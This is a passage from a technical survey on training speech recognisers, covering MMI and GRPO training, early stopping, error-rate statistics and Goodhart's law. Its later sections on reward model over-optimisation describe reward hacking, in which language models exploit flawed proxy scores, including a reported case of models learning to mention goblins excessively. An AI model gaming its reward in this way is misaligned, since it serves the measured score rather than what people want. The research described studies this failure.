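Later systems, called end-to-end recognisers, use a single network to turn sound into text, without an HMM or a pronunciation dictionary. The network often writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a transcription is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the sound and the tokens before it.

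Ordinary training of a neural network recogniser that predicts one token at a time raises the log probability of the correct transcription given the sound, which is the quantity in the MMI criterion. At each step the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one, so the probabilities of all transcriptions do too, and training does not have to approximate a denominator, as lattice-based MMI does. The network also learns which word sequences are likely, whereas MMI training usually keeps the language model fixed. Lattice-based MMI remained in use for HMM-based recognisers, and Haider and colleagues were still refining it in 2022. The 2025 and 2026 systems described below use neither lattices nor extended Baum-Welch.

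A different mismatch replaces the old one. In training, the network predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, but in recognition it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes, and can go on to produce text that nobody spoke.

Minimum word error rate training addresses this by scoring the model's own transcriptions. For each utterance the current model produces a handful of hypotheses yᵢ, and the program counts the word errors Wᵢ in each. In the form given by Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, training lowers

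L = Σᵢ (Wᵢ − W̄) · log P(yᵢ | x)

where x is the sound, Wᵢ is the error rate of hypothesis i and W̄ is the average over the list. If four hypotheses of equal length have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, training raises the probability of the first, lowers that of the last and leaves the middle two alone. The list is new each time. A bad transcription that gains probability will soon turn up in it and lose that probability again, which could not happen with Wegmann's fixed lattices.

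This method uses fresh competing transcriptions and a criterion that counts word errors, but it can still make a recogniser much worse. Novosad applied it to a network of 22 million parameters that had nearly finished training on 100 hours of read speech. The network's word error rate on other, more difficult speech started at 6.67%. In one run it rose to 8.53% after the first pass over a subset of the data and 13.49% after the tenth. Three variants ended between 12.85% and 15.57%.

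Novosad thinks the model had nothing left to learn from. On the training speech, the model's own output had an error rate of 1.09%, and the best of four hypotheses was only 0.007 points lower. With so small a gap, the updates would follow random differences between samples. Novosad suggests that this may be reward hacking, in which training improves the measured reward without improving the real objective, but adds that it could be noise. A second model had a gap over 100 times as large, and its error still drifted upwards by a relative 3.4%.

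The formula may be part of the problem. Novosad removed duplicate hypotheses and gave all the remaining ones equal weight. Halving the probability of a wrong hypothesis then lowers L by the same amount whether it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or from 0.002 to 0.001, although the expected number of errors changes a hundred times less in the second case. L can keep falling indefinitely as wrong hypotheses that the recogniser would never choose become even less probable. It therefore has the old weakness of lacking a finite optimum, even though the method was designed to follow word errors. Without figures for full recognition of the training speech after the collapse, overfitting remains a possible explanation.

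### Reinforcement learning on the error rate

In 2025, engineers began to apply a popular reinforcement learning method for language models to recognisers built on them. In such a recogniser, one network encodes the sound and a language model writes the transcription. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of transcriptions from the current model and gives each a reward r, typically one minus its word error rate. It then computes

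Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

and makes the tokens of transcription i more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. A limit on each update prevents large jumps. A further penalty grows with the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of the model from which training started. Unlike the D imaginary frames of extended Baum-Welch, it limits the total distance from the seed, much as Wegmann had proposed.

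*Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) notes that GRPO with the error rate as reward closely resembles minimum word error rate training. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so one wrong word in one utterance can weigh as much as an empty transcription of another. Suppose three of four transcriptions of an utterance are perfect. If the fourth has one wrong word in twenty, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.95. If it is empty, they are 1, 1, 1 and 0. In both cases, A is 0.58 for each perfect transcription and −1.73 for the fourth.

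In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon applied the method to two recognisers already trained on 88,000 hours of speech. The last two rows of the table cover recordings of meetings, a kind of speech absent from both models' training data.

| Word error rate | 2 billion parameters | With GRPO | 8 billion parameters | With GRPO |
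|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Speech | 23.5% | 21.5% | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Audiobooks, five languages | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| European Parliament, five languages | 10.1% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 56.0% | 20.0% | 100.3% | 22.2% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 87.9% | 37.6% | 228.0% | 39.7% |

The gains on familiar speech are moderate or absent, and the much larger gains on meetings come almost entirely from fewer insertions. With the distant microphone, the larger model's insertions fell from 195 to 9 per 100 words, while its deletions rose from 17 to 20. The reward encourages fewer insertions even if deletions rise, because an empty transcription has an error rate of 100%, while one that repeats itself for hundreds of words can have an error rate of several thousand per cent.

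*Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) traces the improvement in word error rate on a noisy test to 223 of the 20,347 utterances (1.1%). The model got stuck in a loop on these before GRPO, and GRPO fixed them. On the rest, the models before and after GRPO got words wrong about equally often, although the misspellings after GRPO were closer to the sound.

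Shivakumar and colleagues also compared rewards. One reward was 1 for a perfect transcription and 0 for anything else, so like MMI it depended only on whole transcriptions. On the difficult People's Speech recordings, the smaller model had an error rate of 22.3% with this reward and 21.5% with a reward based on the error rate, probably because a group with no perfect transcription provides no training signal. On the unfamiliar meetings, the two rewards did equally well. Counting errors helps, but most of the improvement does not depend on it.

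The penalty for moving away from the seed model also made little difference. Without it, the smaller model's error rate was slightly lower on two of the three familiar collections and slightly higher on the audiobooks. But training lasted at most 5,000 steps, and the team picked the best version on development data, so the test was unlikely to reveal a slow deterioration like the one Wegmann reported.

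GRPO has an advantage over ordinary training when the training speech is misleading. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, adapted a recogniser to telephone banking with 54 hours of synthetic speech. Ordinary training on the correct transcriptions gave a word error rate of 36.7% on real calls, and GRPO gave 22.1%. They argue that ordinary training teaches the model to invent words, because it forces the model to reproduce every token even where the synthetic audio does not support it. With 54 hours of real speech, ordinary training was slightly better than GRPO (10.3% against 10.8%), and using both in turn was best, at 9.5%.

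### Where the reward fails

Training with a reward based on the error rate can still make a recogniser worse on some recordings. Gao, Li and colleagues at Alibaba found this in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) when they trained on randomly chosen recordings. The word error rate fell from 10.25% to 10.17% on short recordings but rose from 6.35% to 6.63% on recordings longer than 20 seconds, mainly because of more insertions. They then added recordings on which different recognisers disagreed, a reward for getting names and technical terms right, and a reward of −1 for invented or repeated text. With all these additions, the error rate fell to 9.71% on short recordings and 6.03% on long ones. The final run also used more kinds of data, so it does not show how much the new rewards contributed.

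In very noisy recordings, the reward can stop distinguishing between transcriptions. *Mega-ASR* (2026) reports that errors are mostly confused words while the error rate is below about 30%, but that above this level whole sentences are missing or invented. The plain error rate counts both kinds of error alike and hardly varies among very bad transcriptions, so the model gets little guidance where it needs most. *Mega-ASR* therefore penalises repetition and uses a separate reward for each kind of error. *Diarization-Guided Qwen-ASR Adaptation for Multilingual Two-Speaker Conversational Speech* (2026) likewise subtracts penalties for repetition and wrong length from the reward.

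Adding terms to the reward does not always help. With 25 hours of artificial speech and one hour of real speech, Kumar and colleagues got a word error rate of 16.8% from the plain error-rate reward, 17.4% after adding a term for the right length, and 18.3% from a combination of word and character errors. The amount of data had a larger effect. When they increased the artificial speech to 54 hours and kept the single real hour, the error rate rose from 16.8% to 20.3%. The extra data made the training set less like the real calls, although more data would normally reduce overfitting.

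Even the measure used in the final test may be a poor guide when the sample is limited. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that corrects a recogniser's transcripts without retraining any model, and uses a selection set to choose between versions of itself. Choosing by closeness in meaning to the correct text gave a lower word error rate on the test set than choosing by word error rate. The suggested reason is that any edit that removes a mismatch lowers the error rate, including a change between spellings or between words that sound alike, while a measure of meaning favours leaving the transcript alone.

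## When to stop, and what a validation set can tell

The usual way to avoid the late rise in errors under MMI is to stop training early. This works because each iteration moves the parameters only a limited distance, so a shorter run leaves the model closer to its seed. Distance from the seed seems to matter more than the number of iterations, since smaller steps only delayed the rise in Wegmann's runs with fixed lattices.

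Keeping the parameters close to the seed helps prevent overfitting, because parameters that have barely moved can't have adapted much to the training speakers. It also keeps the stored lattices accurate. So when early stopping works, we can't tell from that alone whether it prevented overfitting or inaccurate lattices.

A large benefit from stopping early is weak evidence against ordinary overfitting. Amari, Murata and colleagues developed a statistical theory of overtraining in 1995 and found that, with plenty of data, stopping at even the best moment improves results on new data only slightly. Wegmann's model had about 200 frames of speech per parameter, yet stopping at iteration 14 instead of 100 improved test performance by 30 percentage points, which ordinary overfitting would not easily explain. But the theory assumes that the model family contains the process that produced the data,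 which is false for HMMs and speech.

### Rules for stopping

The simplest rule is a fixed number of iterations, such as the four that Saon and Povey used. It needs no validation data, but a number that suits one system may not suit another. The best number depends on the step size, as above, and on the amount of speech. In Povey and Woodland's telephone experiments, the best iteration came later when there was more speech.

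Most other rules are based on the error on validation data. *Don't stop me now* (2026) formally defines a common one called patience. With a patience of T, training stops after T consecutive passes through the data without an improvement on the best validation result, and the engineer keeps the model that achieved that result. If T is as large as the planned number of passes, training never stops early, and the engineer just chooses the best saved model afterwards.

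Stopping after only a few passes without improvement is risky because real validation curves can have many local minima. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows a small neural network's validation curve, which has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about pass 400. The first deep minimum is at pass 45 and the lowest is at pass 205, where the validation error is only 1.1% lower in relative terms. Whether the extra passes are worth running depends on the cost of computing.

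Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules from three families on 1,296 training runs, covering 12 learning problems. The first family stops when the validation error exceeds its minimum so far by a given percentage. The second does the same but tolerates a larger excess while the training error is still falling quickly. The third stops when the validation error, measured every five passes, has risen a given number of times in a row. The table shows training time and test error relative to the rule that stops at 2% above the minimum. The last column gives the share of runs in which a rule found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 rules found.

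| Stop when the validation error | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| has risen twice in succession | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| is 2% above its minimum | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| is 5% above its minimum | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| has risen eight times in succession | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest of these rules takes about four times as long as the fastest and lowers the test error by about 4%. The only drawback of waiting is the extra time, because every rule returns the best model seen so far, not the last one.

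The choice of validation measure can matter more than the stopping rule. In the photograph experiment by Soudry and colleagues, stopping at the lowest validation loss would have meant missing the later fall in validation errors. For a speech recogniser, the natural choice is the word error rate in a full decode, which also reveals errors that don't show up in the stored lattices.

Holding out validation data leaves less speech for training, so some researchers have looked for stopping rules that don't need it. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposes a rule that uses gradient statistics to test whether the remaining slope of the criterion is larger than sampling noise would produce. Like any rule that uses only the training criterion, it can't detect that the criterion itself has become wrong, so it would probably not have stopped Wegmann's run in time. When lattices are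 out of date, the gradient points in a misleading direction for many utterances at once, so it need not look like noise.

### Stopping as a penalty

Theorists describe early stopping as a form of regularisation. The simplest case has one parameter θ that starts at θ₀ and a loss of (s/2)(θ − θ̂)², where θ̂ is the best value for the training data and s is the curvature, which tells how strongly the data favour that value. Following the slope in tiny steps for a time t covers a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of the distance from θ₀ to θ̂. Alternatively, one can add a penalty (λ/2)(θ − θ₀)² and train to the end, which covers a fraction s/(s + λ). With λ = 1/t, the two are similar:

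| s·t | Stopping at time t | Penalty with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 91% |

Both methods let a parameter move freely where the data are informative and hold it near its starting point where they are not. The two fractions are equal when λ = s/(e^(st) − 1), so this penalty matches early stopping exactly. It depends on the data through s and shrinks towards zero as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the many-parameter version of this result, in which a matrix replaces λ, to test a method for measuring such hidden penalties.

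Early stopping and an explicit penalty give similar but not identical results. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) cites a 2019 result by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani that, for linear models under certain conditions, the expected error with well-timed stopping is at most 1.69 times the error with the penalty. The 2025 paper adds that, when there are many parameters, the best explicit penalty can come close to the theoretical optimum, but the best stopping time cannot.

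MMI training starts from a trained seed model, and theory has begun to cover this case too. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives a similar correspondence for neural networks that start from pretrained weights, in which the sum of the step sizes controls the strength of the penalty. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the correspondence to methods that use other measures of distance, including divergences between probability distributions. These methods resemble extended Baum-Welch, whose steps Hsiao and Schultz connected to such a divergence. However, the MMI criterion for an HMM is much less regular than the problems for which these theorems are strongest.

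Under gradient descent, early stopping gives extra protection to Gaussians with few frames, because the criterion has little curvature in their parameters and they have moved little by the time training stops. In extended Baum-Welch, the constant D usually grows in proportion to a Gaussian's own data, so Gaussians with 100 and 1,000 frames can move equally far in one step. Early stopping then gives no extra protection to the Gaussians with the least data, but I-smoothing does.

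The theoretical result closest to MMI concerns logistic regression, in which training also raises the log posterior of the correct answers. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models with more parameters than training examples. If training stops early, the loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the amount of training data grows. If training continues forever, the weights and the loss on new data both grow without limit. A model stopped early also needs only polynomially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, whereas any model that fits all its training examples perfectly may need exponentially many.

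In that setting the model family is correct and the criterion is exact, so the damage comes entirely from overfitting. Parameters that grow towards infinity are therefore not proof that an approximation is out of date. Wegmann's argument that out-of-date lattices are the cause relies on the comparison with fresh lattices and on the errors in a full decode of the training speech.

*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the squared length of the path that the parameters have followed. As the path lengthens, the penalty grows at a rate of 2λ times the length so far, so training stops when the slope of the original loss has fallen to that value. The parameters follow the same path as they would without the penalty but stop sooner. Once λ is fixed, this needs no validation set, but the obvious way to choose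 λ is to try several values on validation data.

### Reading the curves

A validation curve can show when to stop training without explaining why performance falls. To look for the cause, one can also decode the training speech, both freely and within the stored lattices, and recompute the criterion over fresh lattices with the current model.

| Pattern as training continues | Likely cause | What else could produce it |
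|---|---|---|
| Training error in a full decode falls, held-out error rises | Overfitting | Held-out speech of a different kind; an old list of rivals |
| Training error in a full decode rises, error within the stored lattices falls | Approximation no longer valid | A different language model in the full decode |
| Criterion over fresh lattices rises, and so does training error in a full decode | Criterion does not count errors | Different values of κ in the criterion and the decode; lattices that are still too small |
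| Error falls at one language model scale and rises at another | Wrong scaling | Overconfidence from overfitting |

Wegmann's run with fixed lattices matches the overfitting row between iterations 20 and 30 and later matches the next row. This can happen because a closer fit to the training speech lowers the full-decode training error, while rival transcriptions missing from the lattices raise it. The error starts to rise only when the second effect outweighs the first.

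The gap between the two training errors gives an earlier warning. It had reached 5.6 points by iteration 30, while the full-decode error was still falling. But it is not obvious how large a gap should count as a warning. When Wegmann refreshed only the phone marks, the gap reached 5.8 points by iteration 100, and the full-decode error on the training speech never rose.

One can check the language model scale without retraining, by decoding the validation speech with several values of κ for each saved model. If a new value removes the rise in errors, the balance between acoustic and language model scores was at fault. Some doubt about the cause would remain, because a model made overconfident by overfitting may also improve when its acoustic scores count for less. Wegmann kept κ at 16 in all these experiments, so we don't know whether another value would have recovered part of the loss at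 iteration 100.

Changing one suspected cause and training again, as Wegmann did with the lattices, gives stronger evidence than any of these patterns.

### How noisy is an error rate?

Many of these comparisons come down to a few tenths of a point, so the size of the test set matters. Wegmann's two test sets have 330 and 248 sentences. A scoring report from ISIP, a speech research institute, lists 5,353 words for a 330-sentence *Wall Street Journal* test that appears to be the larger of the two. If the other 248 sentences have the same average length, they add about 4,000 words, for a total of roughly 9,400.

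If every word were an independent trial with error probability p, the standard error of the measured rate over n words would be

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 11.6% and n = 9,400 this is 0.33 points. So if the true error rate is 11.6%, about two thirds of such test sets will give a result between 11.3% and 11.9%.

When the best of several models is chosen by its measured error rate, that measurement tends to be too low. Suppose ten models are equally good and their measured error rates vary independently. On average, the lowest of the ten is 1.54 standard errors below the true error rate, so the chosen model looks 0.5 points better than it is. With 100 models, the bias grows to 0.8 points.

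Successive iterations of one training run get mostly the same words wrong, so their error rates are far from independent. A difficult sentence raises all the rates together and hardly affects which iteration looks best. If every pair of measured rates has a correlation of 0.9, the bias from choosing among ten iterations is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9), which reduces it from 0.5 to 0.16 points. The curve is often so flat near its minimum that choosing the wrong iteration raises the true error rate very little, and the main effect of the bias is to make the reported error rate too low.

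### Comparing models on the same speech

Shared errors also make it easier to compare two models, if the test takes them into account. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, recommend two such tests. One of these, McNemar's test, counts only the words that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Wegmann's best models with fixed and fresh lattices had error rates of 11.6% and 10.1%, or about 1,090 and 949 errors in 9,400 words. If the two models share 700 of these errors, and we ignore inserted words, 390 words are wrong only with fixed lattices and 249 only with fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is then √(390 + 249), about 25 words or 0.27 points. Testing each model on separate speech would raise it to 0.45 points.

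McNemar's test requires errors to be independent of each other, so Gillick and Cox consider it most suitable for isolated words. In continuous speech, one wrong word often leads the language model to choose another. Their matched-pairs test allows for this by working with whole segments, such as sentences. It takes the difference between the two models' error counts in each of the n segments, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

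z = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

A z above about 2 or below about −2 would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in 20. Errors within a segment may depend on each other, but the segments must be independent.

Efron's bootstrap can do the same job by resampling the test set. It draws sentences at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the original size, then computes the difference between the two models on that set. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

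But sentences by the same speaker are not independent either. If someone's accent causes a model to make more errors, it will do so in every sentence that person reads. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, therefore draw whole blocks, such as all the sentences by one speaker. They tested both versions on simulated error counts for 3,000 utterances, with a known difference between two recognisers. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained that difference when each block had 30 utterances.

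| Correlation within a block | Drawing single utterances | Drawing whole blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.4 | 41.2% | 95.9% |

On real recordings, drawing whole blocks made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide for conversations and twice as wide for meetings. Both improvements that Liu and Peng tested remained significant. They grouped utterances into blocks by known speaker or conversation. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to estimate the blocks from the data instead.

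Wegmann's test sentences come from only 18 speakers, about 32 sentences each. If sentences by the same speaker have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + 31ρ, so even ρ = 0.1 would double the standard error. Drawing whole blocks, one per speaker, would correct for this only roughly, because the method works best with many blocks. A simpler check is to count the speakers for whom each model does better. If one model does better for 14 of the 18, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets* (Marcus, 1989) proposed this kind of sign test, among other tests, but applied it to the recognisers' confidence in their answers.

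The gain from fresh lattices is therefore less certain than the significance level of 0.001 suggests. Wegmann picked both minima on the test speech, which favours the run with fresh lattices because it included over 60 similar iterations. The error rate moved between 10.1% and 10.9% over those iterations, so 10.5% is a fairer figure and reduces the gain to about 1.1 points. If accounting for the speakers doubles the standard error of 0.27 points, this gain is about two standard errors. A real improvement is still likely, but its size is uncertain.

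These tests compare two finished models, not the methods that trained them. Training again on different speech might favour the other method, and adding test speech doesn't show how much the result varies with the training data. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich found that McNemar's test was the only one of five with an acceptable rate of false alarms when each method can be run only once. When each method can be run ten times, Dietterich recommends a test that trains repeatedly on different halves of the data, because it measures this variation directly.

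Halving the standard error takes a test set with four times as much speech. If speakers account for most of the variation, the extra speech has to come from new speakers. *Optimizing speech recognition evaluation using stratified sampling* recommends first measuring the variance on existing test data to work out how much new speech is worth transcribing.

### What validation speech should resemble

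A validation set can reveal only the problems that occur in it. If its speakers also appear in the training set, a model can overfit to their voices and still score well. The microphone, vocabulary and language model also matter. Wegmann's test speech came from a single type of microphone, and the smaller test set excluded every sentence with a word outside the 5,000-word vocabulary. The training iteration that does best on that speech may not be the best for a telephone call with many unfamiliar names.

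Vertanen's *Baseline WSJ Acoustic Models for HTK and Sphinx* gives an example of how badly results can transfer. Three programs used the same type of acoustic model to search for the best transcription. Vertanen adjusted one of them, Sphinx-2, to match another, Sphinx-3, on a test with a 5,000-word vocabulary. A second test used sentences from a different newspaper and a 60,000-word vocabulary.

| Program | 5,000 words | 60,000 words |
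|---|---|---|
| PocketSphinx | 10.2% | 38.8% |
| Sphinx-2 | 10.1% | 39.8% |
| Sphinx-3 | 10.2% | 31.1% |

On the easier test, there is nothing to choose between them. On the harder one, Sphinx-3 is better by nearly eight points.

Documentation from LDC, the consortium that distributes the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, lists separate evaluation tests for non-native speakers, unknown microphones, background noise and spontaneous dictation, so the organisers evidently did not expect one test to cover everything. Even two similar sets can differ in difficulty. In a 2001 report by ISIP, tuning lowered the error rate on 300 development sentences from 10.8% to 10.1%, and the tuned system had an error rate of 8.3% on the evaluation set. A validation set is therefore more useful for ranking models than for predicting the error rate on other speech.

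### Why the test set must be separate

Each decision based on a validation set fits the model partly to the chance features of that set. Suppose an engineer tries 20 changes that make no real difference, one after the other, and keeps each one that lowers the measured error. If a change flips about 90 of the 9,400 words between right and wrong, chance alone moves the error rate up or down by about 0.1 points. Keeping only the favourable changes lowers the measured error by 0.04 points per attempt on average, or 0.8 points after all 20, even though the model is no better on new speech.

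Held-out data also directly shape the training when they are used for early stopping, as *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning* points out. Prechelt calls it a common error to tune settings on the test data. In the November 1992 evaluation, the test speech came on three separate discs, for use with earlier discs of training and development speech, according to LDC's *November 1992 ARPA Continuous Speech Recognition Benchmark Tests Corpora and Instructions*.

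That separation is hard to maintain once everyone has the test speech. Vertanen tuned the language model scale and other search settings on the November 1992 test set, then compared models on the same set. Wegmann also used this set in 2010 and chose the best iterations on it. Wegmann's smaller test set consists of every other sentence from a larger collection. Choosing the iterations on the sentences in between, which come from the same ten speakers, would have been a partial remedy.

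## Experiments with other proxy objectives in machine learning

Other machine learning systems can also get worse while their training score rises. Since 2022, researchers have measured the same pattern in language models, where the score usually comes from another model that imitates human judgement. Such a score is a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what people want. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

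### Four ways a proxy can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of these, regressional Goodhart, with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates are on average less able than their height suggests. Choosing the training iteration with the lowest measured error introduces the same kind of bias.

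In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. MMI training with old lattices fits this description. Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy doesn't improve the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately exploits the proxy.

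Gao and colleagues also count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The law therefore covers several of the rival explanations of the MMI puzzle and can't distinguish between them.

Ordinary noise in the proxy is not enough to make true performance fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy score c, the average true quality is

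c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

which keeps rising with c. If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real. Rare large errors change the picture. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a heavy enough tail, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. In the invented example below, quality and noise both have variance 1, but in the second row one error in 100 comes from a distribution ten times as wide.

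| Average true quality at a proxy score of | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors only | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| One error in 100 from the wide distribution | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the second row, a score of 8 is almost always due to a large error in the proxy rather than an outstanding answer.

### A large model in place of people

No formula gives the quality of an answer to an open question, so developers of language models ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score R. The scores are meant to predict the comparisons, with the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B equal to

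1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the same expression as the MMI posterior of a correct transcription with a single rival. Finally, the developers train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to get high scores from the reward model, which normally stays fixed during this step.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the model's scores become misleading. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 90,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy only against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

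They optimised using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters. For both, they measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

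best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Roughly speaking, α describes the early benefit and β how fast it wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a more demanding test than fitting a curve afterwards. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

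| Answers drawn (n) | 10 | 147 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Gold score | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β). Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. Best-of-n would need about 24 million answers to reach the new peak, compared with 147 for the old one, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

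Larger proxies had a smaller β, so one could optimise against them for longer. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they were barely better than chance. Four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Some of the damage is therefore a kind of indirect overfitting, in which a reward model learns too little from a small sample and the policy then exploits its mistakes. A larger policy did not over-optimise faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

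Gao and colleagues also tried penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty had an effect like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The gold model is a stand-in for human judgement. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000, according to the proxy, was a definition of a pothole, which had a higher gold score of 0.55. The experiment measures how the proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's, and leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and human judgement.

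### How far the data allow one to go

The effect also occurs in some later methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of their answers rises and then falls as the distance grows. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

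Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the amount of data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The model treats the true qualities of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best possible result is to pick the best of those 2M answers, which on average beats a typical answer by at most about σ√(2 log 2M).

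Distance sets a second limit. If the policy's divergence from its start is K, its average gain Δ satisfies, for every positive t,

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Together, the two limits mean that the gain grows no faster than √min(log M, K). Once K reaches about log M, moving further brings nothing that the comparisons can support. Ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of divergence.

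To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √log M closely. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiment supports the exact formula less strongly than it supports the general finding that extra data help very slowly. The peak scores are also higher than a developer could expect, because Aouad and colleagues located the peaks using gold scores, which a developer would not have.

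The theory explains why quality levels off, but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the expected quality of each answer given the data, and optimising it harder can't lower the average quality. For quality to fall, the proxy must overestimate the quality of answers unlike those it was trained on.

### Retraining the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β · d · log k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same and distances add up. A second round would then add 0.69 · βd, a third another 0.41 · βd and a fourth another 0.29 · βd.

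Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models: a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million and a gold model with 7 billion. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and went below zero once the divergence passed about 200. When they restarted the policy from its original parameters each round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive at the same divergences. The gains shrank after three rounds, as the logarithm would suggest, and a little over-optimisation remained in every variant.

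Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, partly because it provided more data. But training on only the newest comparisons, of which there were no more than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so using recent comparisons helps regardless of the amount of data.

The policy's starting point also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves little for further training to select from.

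Collecting fresh answers helps little if they are judged wrongly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on these scores learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train new models, until several models mentioned creatures excessively.

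### Automatic graders

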